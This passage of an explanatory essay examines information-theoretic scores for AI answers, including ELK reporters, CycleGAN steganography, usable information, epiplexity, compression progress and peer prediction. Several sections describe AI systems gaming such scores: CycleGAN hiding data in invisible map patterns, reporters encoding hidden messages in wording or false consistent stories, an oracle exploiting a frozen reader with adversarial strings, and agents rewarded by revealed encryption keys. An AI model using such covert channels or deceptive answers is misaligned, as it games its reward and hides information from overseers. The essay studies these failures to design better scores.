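| Gain for an asker who suspects an unknown table | 0 | 0 |

Only a reader that knows the table gains the full 3 bits. A model can learn the table from a record of past answers and true locations. An asker who opened the right box after every answer could learn it too, but nobody can learn it for questions whose correct answers remain unknown.

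All 40,320 tables score exactly 3 bits, so the score does not favor the one table in which every box keeps its own name. If the oracle answers plainly, something other than the score must be the cause, such as the text it was first trained on or the way its builder searches for good outputs.

*On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) demonstrates this with networks that convert images into lists of numbers. Because the networks were reversible, their output had the highest possible mutual information with the image at every setting, so the exact score could not guide training. Yet at some settings a simple classifier sorted images more accurately from the output than from raw pixels, and at others less accurately. Training did find useful settings, but only because it used estimates of mutual information that happened to be biased in their favour.

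### Photographs hidden in maps

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a code of this kind in a trained system. CycleGAN is a method for training networks to turn one type of image into another. The researchers trained the networks on unpaired sets of about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, learned to turn a photograph into a map, and another, G, learned to turn a map into a photograph.

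Training imposed two requirements. The outputs had to look real to two further networks, which learned to detect fakes. Converting a photograph x to a map and back also had to return the original, with a penalty of

‖G(F(x)) − x‖

for any difference, and a matching penalty for maps. The hope was that F would keep information about the photograph in the meaningful features of the map. This resembles scoring a summary by how well a reader can rebuild the document from it, except that here the reader trains alongside the writer.

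An ordinary map can't meet the second requirement. Suppose a stretch of map could equally well come from any of 1,024 photographs that differ in roof colours and tree positions. G would return the right photograph only once in 1,024 attempts, unless the map contained another 10 bits.

After training, the reconstructions were nearly identical to the originals. One photograph showed black dots on a white roof. The generated map showed the same area as solid grey, yet the dots reappeared perfectly when G turned the map back into a photograph. Chu and colleagues saw this with nearly every photograph they tried and with other sets of images. When they increased the contrast of a generated map, its blank areas showed a fine pattern that was absent from a real map treated the same way.

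They then added noise to the maps to find out what G relied on. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint for a person to notice, changed the reconstruction nearly as much as far stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which altered broader patches of the map, had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the faint pattern rather than in the roads and buildings that a person would see.

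Images have plenty of room for such patterns. If F can set each pixel to either of two neighbouring brightness levels without anyone noticing, a map of 256 by 256 pixels can hide 65,536 bits. The maps had to look right and be informative, and the hidden pattern satisfied both requirements, although neither called for secrecy.

### Answers that are useful to another AI

A similar problem affects a plan for making AI systems report what they know. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a series of actions. If a thief will take the diamond and rig the camera to show it still in place, the predictor must represent the rigging somewhere in its internal state to forecast the picture correctly. Another part, the reporter, reads that internal state and answers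 people's questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

People can train the reporter only on cases they understand themselves, and two very different reporters do equally well on those. A direct translator puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief has rigged the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is still there. The builder needs something that favours the direct translator.

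The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward a reporter for varied answers. The human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same, while the direct translator's answers also depend on what really happened, so the reward was meant to favour the direct translator. But a reporter could also earn it by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video.

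Several entrants therefore proposed rewarding only useful variety. The builder trains a second AI to perform a task using the reporter's answers, then rewards the reporter according to how much the answers helped. In the most common version, the task is to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers inside its network. In others, the second AI forecasts later observations or defends the sensors against tampering. If theft has a 50% chance and the video looks the same either way, the human simulator's answer gives the second AI no information about the theft, while an honest answer gives it 1 bit. The Alignment Research Center considered the idea most plausible when the second AI has limited computing power, because it might then be unable to extract information from answers that merely use the activations as random numbers.

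In the first counterexample, the reporter hides a message in its phrasing. If a long answer has ten places where either of two synonyms would do, the reporter can word it in 1,024 ways, and its choice can give the second AI 10 bits of information about the activations. A false answer with a hidden message could then score 10 bits, compared with 1 bit for a true answer in fixed wording.

A reporter can also encode information in its replies to questions that people can't answer. Suppose there are 100 such questions, each with a 95% chance that the true answer is "yes". The true answers carry at most about 29 bits because each is so predictable. A reporter that uses each "yes" or "no" as a binary digit, regardless of the truth, can send 100 bits. The Alignment Research Center believes that channels like these are essentially always available, and it gave only an honourable mention to proposals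 that failed in this way.

Some entrants tried to close both channels. The builder can remove variation in phrasing, for example by having a separate program rewrite every answer in standard words, or can ask only questions with a few possible answers. To stop a reporter from inventing each answer independently, the builder can require the answers to be consistent. For example, three yes-or-no questions might ask whether the diamond is on its pedestal, whether the pedestal is empty and whether the diamond is elsewhere. Only two of the eight combinations of answers make sense, so the reporter can send 1 bit instead of 3.

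In the harder counterexample, the reporter gets around these fixes by hiding the message in a consistent story. It could describe events on the far side of the moon, which nothing else it says would contradict. The builder can avoid asking about such irrelevant events, but a possible burglary also leaves many details open, including whether it happened. The reporter can again send 10 bits by choosing between two plausible versions of each of ten independent details. The story is clear and fluent but false, so it may do more harm than an answer the asker can see is gibberish.

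These counterexamples are thought experiments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe even one plausible case in which it fails, even if it usually works. CycleGAN makes the simple version of hidden encoding believable. The harder version requires an efficient way to turn messages into consistent stories, which the Alignment Research Center calls an additional pessimistic assumption. The center awarded prizes to proposals that failed only in the harder version. Research on the problem continues, and Friedl (2026) and four co-authors define it precisely using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what influences an agent's choices and rewards.

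### Choosing a different reader

A private code works only if the reader can decode it. The builder can therefore train a reader on ordinary text and freeze it before the oracle's training begins. If the frozen reader interprets box names literally, using the private table no longer raises the oracle's score. Freezing the reader rules out every code that it and the oracle would have to develop together. Yu and colleagues' reward for reasoning lacks this protection because the model being trained both writes and reads the reasoning.

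A frozen reader can still decode any code it learned earlier. If it learned Morse code, a correct answer in Morse may score as well as one in English. The reader's errors are a bigger problem. Suppose some meaningless string of punctuation makes the reader assign 99.9% probability to box 6. The string's gain is log₂(0.999/0.125) ≈ 3.00 bits, slightly more than the plain answer's 2.90. If the oracle can find such a string for each box, the reader's errors give it a new private table.

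Chu and colleagues showed that such errors can be easy to find. They held the trained network G fixed and searched for small changes to a map that would make G produce a chosen photograph. This worked with almost any map, and the altered map looked the same as the original. The changes needed became smaller as CycleGAN trained, which suggests that joint training had made G easier to exploit. Earlier researchers had found that the same attack on another type of image network required noticeable changes. So freezing a reader before training the oracle may make exploitation harder, but it doesn't prevent it.

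Freezing also conflicts with the plan to reward answers that are useful to another AI. The second AI has to learn how answers relate to the predictor's activations, or even honest answers won't help it. The builder could train it on human-written answers before freezing it, but people can write these only for cases they understand, and the plan is meant for cases they don't.

Using many different frozen readers excludes codes that depend on the peculiarities of one. If the string of punctuation works on one reader and leaves two others at 12.5%, its average gain falls to 1.00 bit, well below the plain answer's. The oracle could then find a separate string for each reader and join all three. If each reader ignores the strings meant for the others, the average gain returns to 3.00 bits. The builder can prevent this by keeping some readers out of training and using them only for checks. Errors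 that all the readers share would remain, and models that learned from similar text may share many. Adding readers that keep learning alongside the oracle gives no protection, because they will all learn the oracle's table.

The Alignment Research Center raises a related objection to training many reporters and keeping those that agree. The method helps only if some reporters are already honest. If training favours one kind of dishonest reporter, selecting for agreement will probably favour it further.

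When people score the answers, an answer in a code they can't understand gets no credit. But people are slow, and training may require a great many scored answers. If the builder trains a model to imitate their judgments, a frozen reader is again scoring the oracle, which can exploit that reader's errors. People also make mistakes, like the asker who went to the wrong shop because it had received foreign newspapers.

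A false answer can even score higher than a true one if the builder scores human readers on predicting what they will observe instead of what is true. In the example of the thief who rigs the camera, someone who is told that the diamond is still there might give a 99% chance to seeing it on the video, while someone who is told the truth might give that only 10%. The video does show a diamond, so the false answer scores log₂(0.99/0.10) ≈ 3.31 bits more. The Alignment Research Center doubts that rewarding usefulness to a human would produce an honest reporter, because the human simulator's answers fit the way people already think the world works and so help them predict the video better.

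### A penalty for unusual language

The builder can also subtract λ points for each bit of an answer's surprisal under a fixed model of ordinary language. This works against gibberish. If the string of punctuation has 50 bits more surprisal than "Box 6" and gains only 0.10 bits more, the plain answer scores higher for any λ above about 0.002.

The penalty has no effect on the private table, since "Box 3" is as ordinary a phrase as "Box 6". It makes sense to combine the penalty, which deals with the punctuation, with a frozen reader, which deals with the table. The penalty also doesn't discourage choices between common synonyms, because all 1,024 wordings of the earlier answer can be normal English with about the same surprisal.

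One could instead charge for variety itself, at λ points per bit of entropy in the oracle's answers. Suppose each answer A is fully determined by the thing the reader has to guess, such as the predictor's activations. The answers then share H(A) bits with it, and a reader that understands them earns the oracle a net score of

H(A) − λH(A) = (1 − λ)H(A).

If the penalty weight λ is below 1, every extra bit of hidden message still raises the score, until there is nothing left to reveal. If λ is above 1, the oracle scores best by giving the same answer every time. No value of λ penalizes hidden messages without also penalizing honest content, because both consist of variation in the output. The penalty works better when the reader has to guess only which box holds the coin. The answer can then gain at most 3 bits, so even a small penalty discourages needless variation in wording.

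None of these penalties compares the asker's knowledge with what the frozen reader was trained on. If someone asks why a bridge fell down, a correct explanation in the language of structural engineering is ordinary text to a model trained on thousands of engineering reports. The explanation can get the highest score from every frozen reader even if the person who asked can't understand it.

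## Can a score give credit for the computation an answer saves?

Some questions already determine their answers. The smaller prime factor of 8,051 is 83, because 8,051 = 83 × 97, and anyone can work this out without learning anything new about the world. A reader with unlimited computing power knows the answer as soon as it has read the question. It gives 83 a probability of 1 both before and after the oracle replies, so the logarithmic gain is

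log₂ 1 − log₂ 1 = 0.

A copy of the question and an empty answer also score 0. Kolmogorov complexity produces the same tie. A short program that tries one divisor after another can print the smaller prime factor of any number in the question, even one with 600 digits, so K(answer|question) is at most a small constant, as it is for the copy.

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this kind of result the scandal of deduction. If the conclusion of a valid argument contains no information beyond its premises, it is hard to explain what people gain by deducing it. Carnap and Bar-Hillel had accepted the result for an ideal receiver who knows all of mathematics. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a modern example. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules and a learning algorithm, both short to describe. By Shannon's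 and Kolmogorov's measures it gained almost no information, yet it plays better than any human and its network stores megabytes of information about the game.

Ignoring computation can also make a useless answer look perfect. Suppose the oracle knows that the coin is in box 6. It replies with a 600-digit number that is the product of two 300-digit primes, and the hundredth digit of the smaller prime is 6. The asker knows that this digit gives the box number, so the answer is not in a private code. A reader with unlimited computing power could factor the number and gain all 3 bits, but a real asker has no practical way to factor it and still thinks all eight boxes are equally likely.

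### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, deal with both cases by specifying what the reader can do. They start with a predictive family V, which is a set of permitted readers. Each reader f turns a message x into probabilities for the target, and f[x](y) is the probability it gives to the value y. It also has probabilities f[∅](y) for when there is no message. The definitions are

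H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any reader in V achieves

H_V(Y|∅) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](y) that any reader in V achieves

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

The last quantity is the usable information, or V-information, that the message X gives about the target Y. The family V must also allow readers to ignore the message, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

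Suppose the target is which half of the row the coin is in, left or right, with equal chances. The oracle sends two binary digits. It picks the first at random, then makes the second the same if the coin is on the left and different if it is on the right. The pair determines the half, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Let V contain only readers that look at a single digit. Each digit on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1 wherever the coin is, so the best such reader still gives each half 50%. The usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

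Suppose a program then replaces the first digit with 0 if the two digits match and 1 if they differ. A reader that looks only at the first digit can now determine which half holds the coin, so the usable information rises to 1 bit. Processing the message has increased its usable information, but it cannot increase mutual information, by the data-processing inequality.

Xu and colleagues make the same point with RSA, a widely used encryption method. Encryption is a form of recoding, so it leaves the text's mutual information with any target unchanged. But a person or language model can use almost none of the information in the encrypted text until it is decrypted.

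Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, write that usable information violates the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) maintains that it does not, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. Under either description, the inequality holds for mutual information but has no counterpart for usable information.

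Unlike mutual information, usable information can be greater in one direction than in the other. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but recovering them from their product is believed to be very slow. For readers that can do only quick calculations, the primes therefore give much more usable information about the product than the product gives about the primes. A score based on usable information can give an oracle credit for finding the primes.

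Answers to the question about 8,051 now differ in value. Suppose the reader can see that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide the number, and knows that the smaller factor can't exceed its square root, about 89.7. That leaves 21 primes as candidates. If the reader finds them equally likely, "83" gains log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits, and a copy of the question gains nothing. The false answer "79" does little harm if the reader checks it with one division, and even gains log₂(21/20) ≈ 0.07 bits because the check rules out one candidate.

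The oracle could also reply that 8,051 = 90² − 7². A reader who remembers that a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b) gets the full 4.4 bits from this, while one who has never seen the identity may get none. The choice of V therefore determines which reader's understanding the score measures.

### Scoring one answer at a time

Usable information is an average over messages. Ethayarajh and colleagues define a version for a single message x and true value y, which they call pointwise V-information:

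PVI(x→y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y).

Here g′ is the reader in V that predicts best with messages, and g is the one that predicts best without them. This is the logarithmic gain for the best permitted readers. To estimate it, the researchers fine-tune a language model twice, once on real texts and once on blanks, and compare the probabilities the two versions give to the correct label of a new text. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which restates both measures, calls it a key strength that they allow many different comparisons on a common scale of bits.

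On three sets of labelled sentences, the average pointwise value was between 2.45 and 3.03 bits higher when BERT predicted the label correctly than when it did not. The sentence "Cynthia chewed.", which is labelled ungrammatical in one set, scored −3.51 bits, meaning that the model gave that label about one-eleventh of the probability it gave without the sentence. Some of the lowest-scoring sentences were mislabelled, so a large negative score is a reason to check the answer key as well as the answer.

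The readers may also depend on crude clues. In a popular dataset for detecting hate speech, 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information BERT could use to predict the label. An oracle scored by such a reader could do well by choosing the right words, even if it explained little.

A conditional version of usable information handles repetition by measuring only what a message adds to what the reader already has. *Measuring Adversarial Datasets* (2023) describes one such score, REV, for the reasons people or models give for a label. REV counts only information about the label that the input or the label itself doesn't already provide, so a reason that only restates the question and the answer should get no credit.

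Usable information still doesn't solve the problem of private codes. Its definition uses whichever reader in V does best with the oracle's messages. If V includes every reader that can look up eight entries, one of them has the oracle's private table for the boxes built in, and the coded answers score 3 bits. The code based on prime factors fails only if the oracle keeps using new numbers. If it uses the same eight products every time, a reader can memorise which box each one stands for without factoring anything. Finzi and colleagues make the related criticism that V limits how long a reader may take to predict, but not how long it takes to find that reader, so the best one in theory may be far from any that people could train in practice.

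### Charging for running time

Kolmogorov complexity can take computation into account too. Its time-bounded version, Kᵗ(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Let p be the smaller prime factor of the 600-digit number N. Without a time limit, K(p|N) is a small constant. If t is too small for factoring, and factoring is as hard as cryptographers believe, the program must contain a large part of p, which takes hundreds of bits. Once the oracle has stated p, a very short program can copy it, and the drop in complexity gives the oracle credit for finding the factor.

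Herrmann and Schmidhuber plot the shortest available description of an object against the running time allowed. The curve starts at the object's full length and falls whenever extra time makes a shorter description possible. They suggest applying this to a language model's written reasoning, with the number of reasoning steps as the running time and the surprisal of the correct answer as the description length. For the reader with 21 candidate factors, the curve starts at 4.4 bits and drops to 0 when the reasoning reaches 90² − 7² and the reader recognises the identity.

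A fixed time limit makes the score change abruptly. If the reader has just enough time to factor N, the answer is worth almost nothing, but with slightly less time it is worth hundreds of bits. Leonid Levin's complexity measure avoids this by charging for time on a logarithmic scale:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (program length + log₂ of the number of steps), over all programs that print x.

If running time is measured by its base-2 logarithm, doubling it adds 1 bit. When factoring a number takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, stating a factor saves about 100 bits. Finding the factor 83 of 8,051 by dividing by each prime from 7 up takes 20 divisions, and checking it takes one, so stating it saves log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits.

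A score that counts computation time also penalizes some irrelevant material. Suppose a reader needs 8 steps to read "Box 6" and 1,008 steps if 1,000 coin flips come first. The flips lower the score by log₂(1,008/8) ≈ 7 bits, more than twice what the whole question is worth. But they don't lower it if they come after the answer, since the fastest program stops reading once it has the box number.

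Charles Bennett's logical depth measures computation in time rather than bits. The depth of a string is roughly the time a computer needs to produce it from its shortest description. The LessWrong post *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence* gives examples. A long string of ones is shallow because a tiny program prints it quickly. A string of random digits is also shallow because its shortest description is the string itself, which only needs printing. A list of the answers to a long series of logic puzzles is deeper because its short description ("solve these puzzles in order") takes a long time to follow.

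A score could use the answer's depth for a computer that already has the question. A copy of the question and a record of coin flips would both score very low, and a prime factor of a 600-digit number would score very high. But depth has no upper limit and doesn't depend on what the asker wants to know. An oracle that maximises it would answer the question about the coin with the results of the longest calculation it could run, such as the solutions to a million logic puzzles.

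The LessWrong post proposes that an extremely powerful machine should maximise the depth of the universe relative to human history, divided by the universe's overall depth. This was meant to preserve humanity by favouring computations that build on what people have already done. Commenters replied that the machine could encode deep results in human-shaped objects, or force people to act as parts of a giant computer. The proposer changed the formula during the discussion and later agreed that something was seriously wrong with the formulas.

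### Structure and noise

A record of coin flips contains many bits but nothing to learn. Finzi and colleagues introduce epiplexity to measure only the part of some data that a reader with limited computing power can learn. They consider every program P that can give probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

length of P + average of log₂ (1/P(X)).

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the program, and the second is the number needed to describe the data with the program's help. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data and the second is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the patterns that are worth storing in the program, while time-bounded entropy measures what remains unpredictable. Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give every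 sequence the same probability. A sequence that repeats 01 endlessly has low epiplexity and low time-bounded entropy.

The two measures also handle pseudorandom data sensibly. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random key into a much longer sequence that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. If it turns a 100-bit key into 1,000 bits, the Shannon entropy of the output is at most 100 bits, because the key determines the output. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a secure generator the time-bounded entropy is nearly as high as for true coin flips, here about 1,000 bits, and the epiplexity is close to a small constant. Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is only about 100 bits plus a constant, because there is a short, fast program that contains the key and produces the output, whether or not anyone could find it.

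To estimate epiplexity, the researchers train a neural network on the data and record its loss, the average surprisal of what it predicts. The loss doesn't fall on pure noise, and on simple patterns it falls quickly and then levels off. A long, substantial fall suggests that the network is storing a lot of structure, so the area between the loss curve and its final level gives a rough estimate. A more rigorous method trains a second network on data generated by the first and adds up the differences between their predictions, but it usually takes two to ten times as long.

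One experiment used rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule updated each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Language models were given the starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, which produces simple repeating behaviour, they soon made the best possible predictions. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so the data had high time-bounded entropy but no measurable epiplexity. Under rule 54 they improved slowly as they received more computing power, and the data had high epiplexity. The three rules are almost equally short and take the same amount of computation to run.

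More computing power can also reduce the amount of structure a reader needs. In another experiment with rule 54, models with a small computing budget learned increasingly elaborate shortcuts for predicting later rows. Above a certain budget, a different type of model could work through the steps one by one, probably by learning the simple rule itself, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly.

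The order of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with either the moves or the final position first. Inferring the moves from the final position is harder than working out the position from the moves. The harder order gave higher time-bounded entropy and, with enough computing power, higher epiplexity. After further training, models that had learned from the harder order solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and were much better at judging which side was ahead.

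Among roughly equal amounts of text, chess games and small images, text had the most epiplexity and images the least, although the images contained the most total information. More than 99% of that information was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values. Finzi and colleagues suggest that text's high epiplexity helps explain why training on it improves performance on so many other tasks.

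Scoring answers by epiplexity would rule out the record of coin flips but would favor a different useless answer. A vast collection of rule 54 patterns contains no information about the coin, yet it would outscore "Box 6", which contains hardly any structure to learn. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure regardless of its content, and that the structure may be irrelevant to a particular task. They designed it for choosing training data, where broad usefulness matters more than answering one question.

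### Rewarding better compression

A reader can also learn something that makes sense of what it already knows. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for this. The agent stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode the record. Its reward is the number of bits it saves:

reward = C(old program, history) − C(new program, history),

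where C is the cost of storing the history with a given compression program. Both terms cover the same history, including the latest observations, so the agent loses nothing by collecting more data.

The law of gravity is Schmidhuber's main example. Suppose an agent has 1,000 records of falling objects that take 50 bits each to store. With the law, it needs 10 bits per object for the starting position, plus 500 bits to store the law once. The total falls from 50,000 bits to 10,500, and the agent's reward is the 39,500 bits saved. A dark room and a noisy TV both give no reward, because the agent can't improve its compression of either. Schmidhuber argued that the same drive to improve compression explains essential aspects of science, art, music and humour.

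An answer score could reward an oracle for how much its answer improves the asker's compression. A mathematical result or scientific law would then receive credit even if it followed from what the asker already knew. Nobody would have to specify a target or know the right answer.

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, objected after a talk by Schmidhuber that something much less valuable would maximise this reward. A device could encrypt a very regular stream of digits and later reveal the key. The stream looks random until the key appears, and then it can be compressed to almost nothing. The agent gets an enormous reward for learning nothing of interest, and the device can repeat this with a new key.

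Moshe Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, analyses a version of the objection that he credits to Steve Rayhawk. A generator stretches an n-bit seed into a 2n-bit sequence. An agent that can't tell the sequence from noise needs about 2n bits to store it. Once it learns the seed, it can store the seed and the short generator program instead, which takes about n bits. This saves about n bits, and increasing n makes the saving arbitrarily large.

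How much the agent gains from learning the seed depends on how it counts running time. If running time doesn't count, the seed saves nothing, because the agent can already encode the sequence in about n bits. It can store about the first n bits of the sequence, with a program that tries all 2ⁿ possible seeds until one reproduces them.

Looks then considers the speed prior, which favours data that short, fast programs can produce and penalises running time logarithmically. Trying every seed takes roughly n × 2ⁿ steps, whose logarithm is n + log₂ n. Looks compares that with a complexity of about n once the seed is known, and concludes that the gain is at most logarithmic in n. But his estimate leaves out the n bits of the sequence that the search program must store. The estimate holds if complexity is the larger of the program's length and the logarithm of its running time. Levin's measure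 adds the two. The speed prior, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber define it, also adds them but counts length twice. Under Levin's measure, the sequence's complexity is about 2n before the agent learns the seed and about n afterwards, plus small terms, so the gain is again about n.

For a 1,000-bit seed and a 2,000-bit sequence, the approximate costs in bits are:

| How the agent counts cost | Before learning the seed | After | Gain |
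|---|---|---|---|
| Length only, with unlimited time | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| The larger of length and log time (Looks's figures) | 1,010 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Length plus log time | 2,010 | 1,010 | 1,000 |
| Length only, for an agent that can't search all the seeds | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The last row describes the agents for which Schmidhuber proposed the reward. Trying every seed soon becomes impossible, since each extra bit doubles the work. When Finzi and colleagues hid some of the starting cells from models predicting rule 30, the computing power the models needed to reach their best performance also grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

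A generator can also stretch a seed to far more than twice its length. If a 256-bit key produces a trillion bits, revealing the key saves almost a trillion bits. The oracle doesn't need a device if it answers more than one question and the asker's history includes its answers, because it can send the pseudorandom sequence as one answer and the key as the next.

The builder could prevent this by measuring compression only on a fixed archive that the oracle can't add to. But the highest-scoring output would then be the one that compresses the archive most, regardless of what the asker wanted to know. If the archive were full of astronomical observations, a law of planetary motion would score higher than "Box 6". If it contained a huge encrypted file and the oracle knew the key, the key might score highest.

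### Deciding which data matter

Herrmann and Schmidhuber returned to compression progress in 2026, asking how an agent can predict which objects will lead to further progress before it spends much computing power on them. Under two of the three sets of assumptions they study, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, measured on a suitable scale. They conclude that, other things being equal, the most promising object is the one that produced progress most recently. They found a similar pattern in experiments with three simple types of computer, running between about 34 million and 2.3 billion small programs on each. They did not discuss planted pseudorandom data or revealed keys.

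This rule gives an agent no reason to avoid the device that reveals keys. The rule ranks the device highly because it has just produced a large saving, and the device will produce another with the next key. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also consider a new object especially interesting if it makes an agent's existing data easier to compress, as a newly revealed key does for the sequence the agent has already stored.

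The 2026 paper considers the objection that its approach ignores content, and argues that taking content into account amounts to choosing different prior assumptions. For example, an agent might expect steady progress if it recognises a mathematical proof, and none if it recognises noise. Such assumptions help the agent predict whether it will make progress, but not judge whether the progress is worth having. An agent that understood the device perfectly would correctly predict a large reward, so the paper does not answer the objection.

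Looks proposes weighting data by importance. Compressing the pseudorandom sequence would earn no credit, while compressing the knowledge in books or images of human faces would earn some. He admits that this is less elegant than the original principle but thinks it may be more practical. He argues that even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they are rooted in human experience.

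The weights would stop the oracle from earning credit by revealing a key if they gave no value to any data it could plant. But somebody has to choose the weights, and the choice depends on human interests, which a score in bits was supposed to leave out. For a single question, it is natural to put all the weight on the target. The reward is then the number of bits the answer saves a limited reader in describing the target's true value, which is the logarithmic gain for that reader. The oracle earns credit for working out that 83 is a factor of 8,051, but not for revealing a key to irrelevant data. Someone still has to know the true value to calculate the reward.

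## Can other people's or models' answers stand in for the truth?

Computing the logarithmic gain requires the true answer, which nobody has for the questions people would most like to ask an oracle. But other people may have answered the same question. For example, several engineers may have reported on why a bridge fell. If each learned something about the real cause, an answer that names that cause should help predict what the others wrote. The oracle's builder could therefore score an answer A by its mutual information with B, an answer that someone else gave independently.

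In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a scheme of this kind, called peer prediction, to get honest reviews from people whose opinions nobody can check. Kong and Schoenebeck's *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) gave the idea a general basis. In their framework, each informant privately learns something, submits a report, and receives a payment equal to the mutual information between that report and a randomly chosen peer's.

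### Two engineers and a bridge

Suppose a bridge fell because of either a bad weld or a weak foundation, with equal chances. Two engineers inspect it separately, and each identifies the right cause 90% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. The first engineer's average score depends on how she turns her findings into reports:

| What the first engineer reports | Agreement with the second | Mutual information (bits) |
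|---|---|---|
| Her finding | 82% | 0.32 |
| Her finding half the time, a coin toss otherwise | 66% | 0.08 |
| "The weld" every time | 50% | 0 |
| The opposite of her finding every time | 18% | 0.32 |

Honesty does at least as well as any other policy, whatever the second engineer does. By the data-processing inequality, no rule for turning her findings into a report, including one that leaves something out, can make the report share more information with the second engineer's than the findings themselves do.

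The proof assumes that an informant's report depends only on what she learned and perhaps on private coin tosses, not on a secret arrangement with her peer. It also assumes that the scorer knows how often each pair of reports occurs. Kong and Schoenebeck admit that this second assumption is "wishful thinking". They propose estimating the frequencies from many similar questions, or using a single question if the probabilities are already known.

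The last row of the table is a private code, like the oracle's renamed boxes, so it scores as high as honesty. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no truthful scheme can always give honesty a strictly higher score than such a relabelling unless the scheme is given the probabilities in advance.

The logarithmic gain can score a single answer a against a single peer answer b if b takes the place of the truth, which gives log₂ p(b|a) − log₂ p(b). The score is log₂(0.82/0.5) ≈ +0.71 bits when the two engineers agree and log₂(0.18/0.5) ≈ −1.47 bits when they disagree.

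This is better than simply rewarding agreement because it protects people with unusual findings. Suppose bad welds cause only 5% of collapses. An engineer who finds a bad weld should expect her peer to blame the foundation 64% of the time, so a bonus for agreement would tempt her to blame it too. The formula gives her an expected score of +0.21 bits for reporting the weld and −0.11 bits for reporting the foundation, because a match on a rare answer earns much more than a match on a common one.

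### What two answers can share besides the truth

Suppose the question could be about any of roughly a million bridges, so that its entropy is 20 bits. If both engineers only repeat the question, A = B = Q, and

I(A;B) = H(Q) = 20 bits.

Copying the question scored highest when answers were compared with the question, and it also scores well when they are compared with each other. Honest engineers who give only the cause share 0.32 bits of information. If they also name the bridge, they share 20.32 bits, so two engineers who never inspect it can get 98% of the full score just by naming it.

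Conditioning on the question removes this reward. The conditional mutual information is

I(A;B|Q) = H(B|Q) − H(B|A,Q),

the uncertainty about B that A removes for someone who has already read the question. If A = Q, the two terms are equal and the score is 0, whatever B contains. The honest engineers keep their 0.32 bits, because knowing which bridge fell doesn't settle why.

Another shortcut still works. Suppose both engineers' paperwork has the same case number, ending in three random digits that don't appear in the question. If both report only those digits, the score is log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, about thirty times the score for their findings. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because the case number is part of what each engineer privately learned. A complete report includes it, and an engineer who leaves it out loses 10 bits if her peer includes it.

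Reading a case number is also much easier than inspecting a wreck, which may take weeks. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier research that found this problem in peer grading, where every grader relying on the same low-effort shortcut can be an equilibrium. To remedy this, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) proposed asking for the shortcut answer as well as the real one, and then conditioning on the shortcut answer.

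That works only for shortcuts somebody has thought of. Conditioning on everything both informants saw, to catch the rest, removes the answer too. The engineers' findings agree more often than chance only because both depend on the same bridge. If W is a record that establishes the true cause, and the engineers make their mistakes independently, then I(A;B|W) = 0. Someone therefore has to decide which shared information counts as an answer and which counts as background.

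The score can also be inflated when the reader has limited computing power. Two copies of the same model could each add to their answers, A and B, a 128-bit code calculated from the wording of the question Q. The code adds nothing for a reader with unlimited computing power, which could calculate it from Q. But a language model that can't do the calculation can't predict the code in B until it sees the same code in A, so A gets about 128 bits of credit.

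### Scoring reviews with language models

Applying these formulas to written answers requires the probability of one text given another, which a language model can estimate. Lu and colleagues used this approach to score reviews. Their Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM) uses as its score the log-probability that the model assigns to one review given another review of the same item. A variant, GSPPM, also conditions on a synopsis, such as the abstract of the paper under review. The synopsis serves as Q, so a reviewer who only restates the abstract should gain almost nothing. Another language model rewrites both reviews in a standard format before they are scored, so that a shared writing style doesn't count as shared information.

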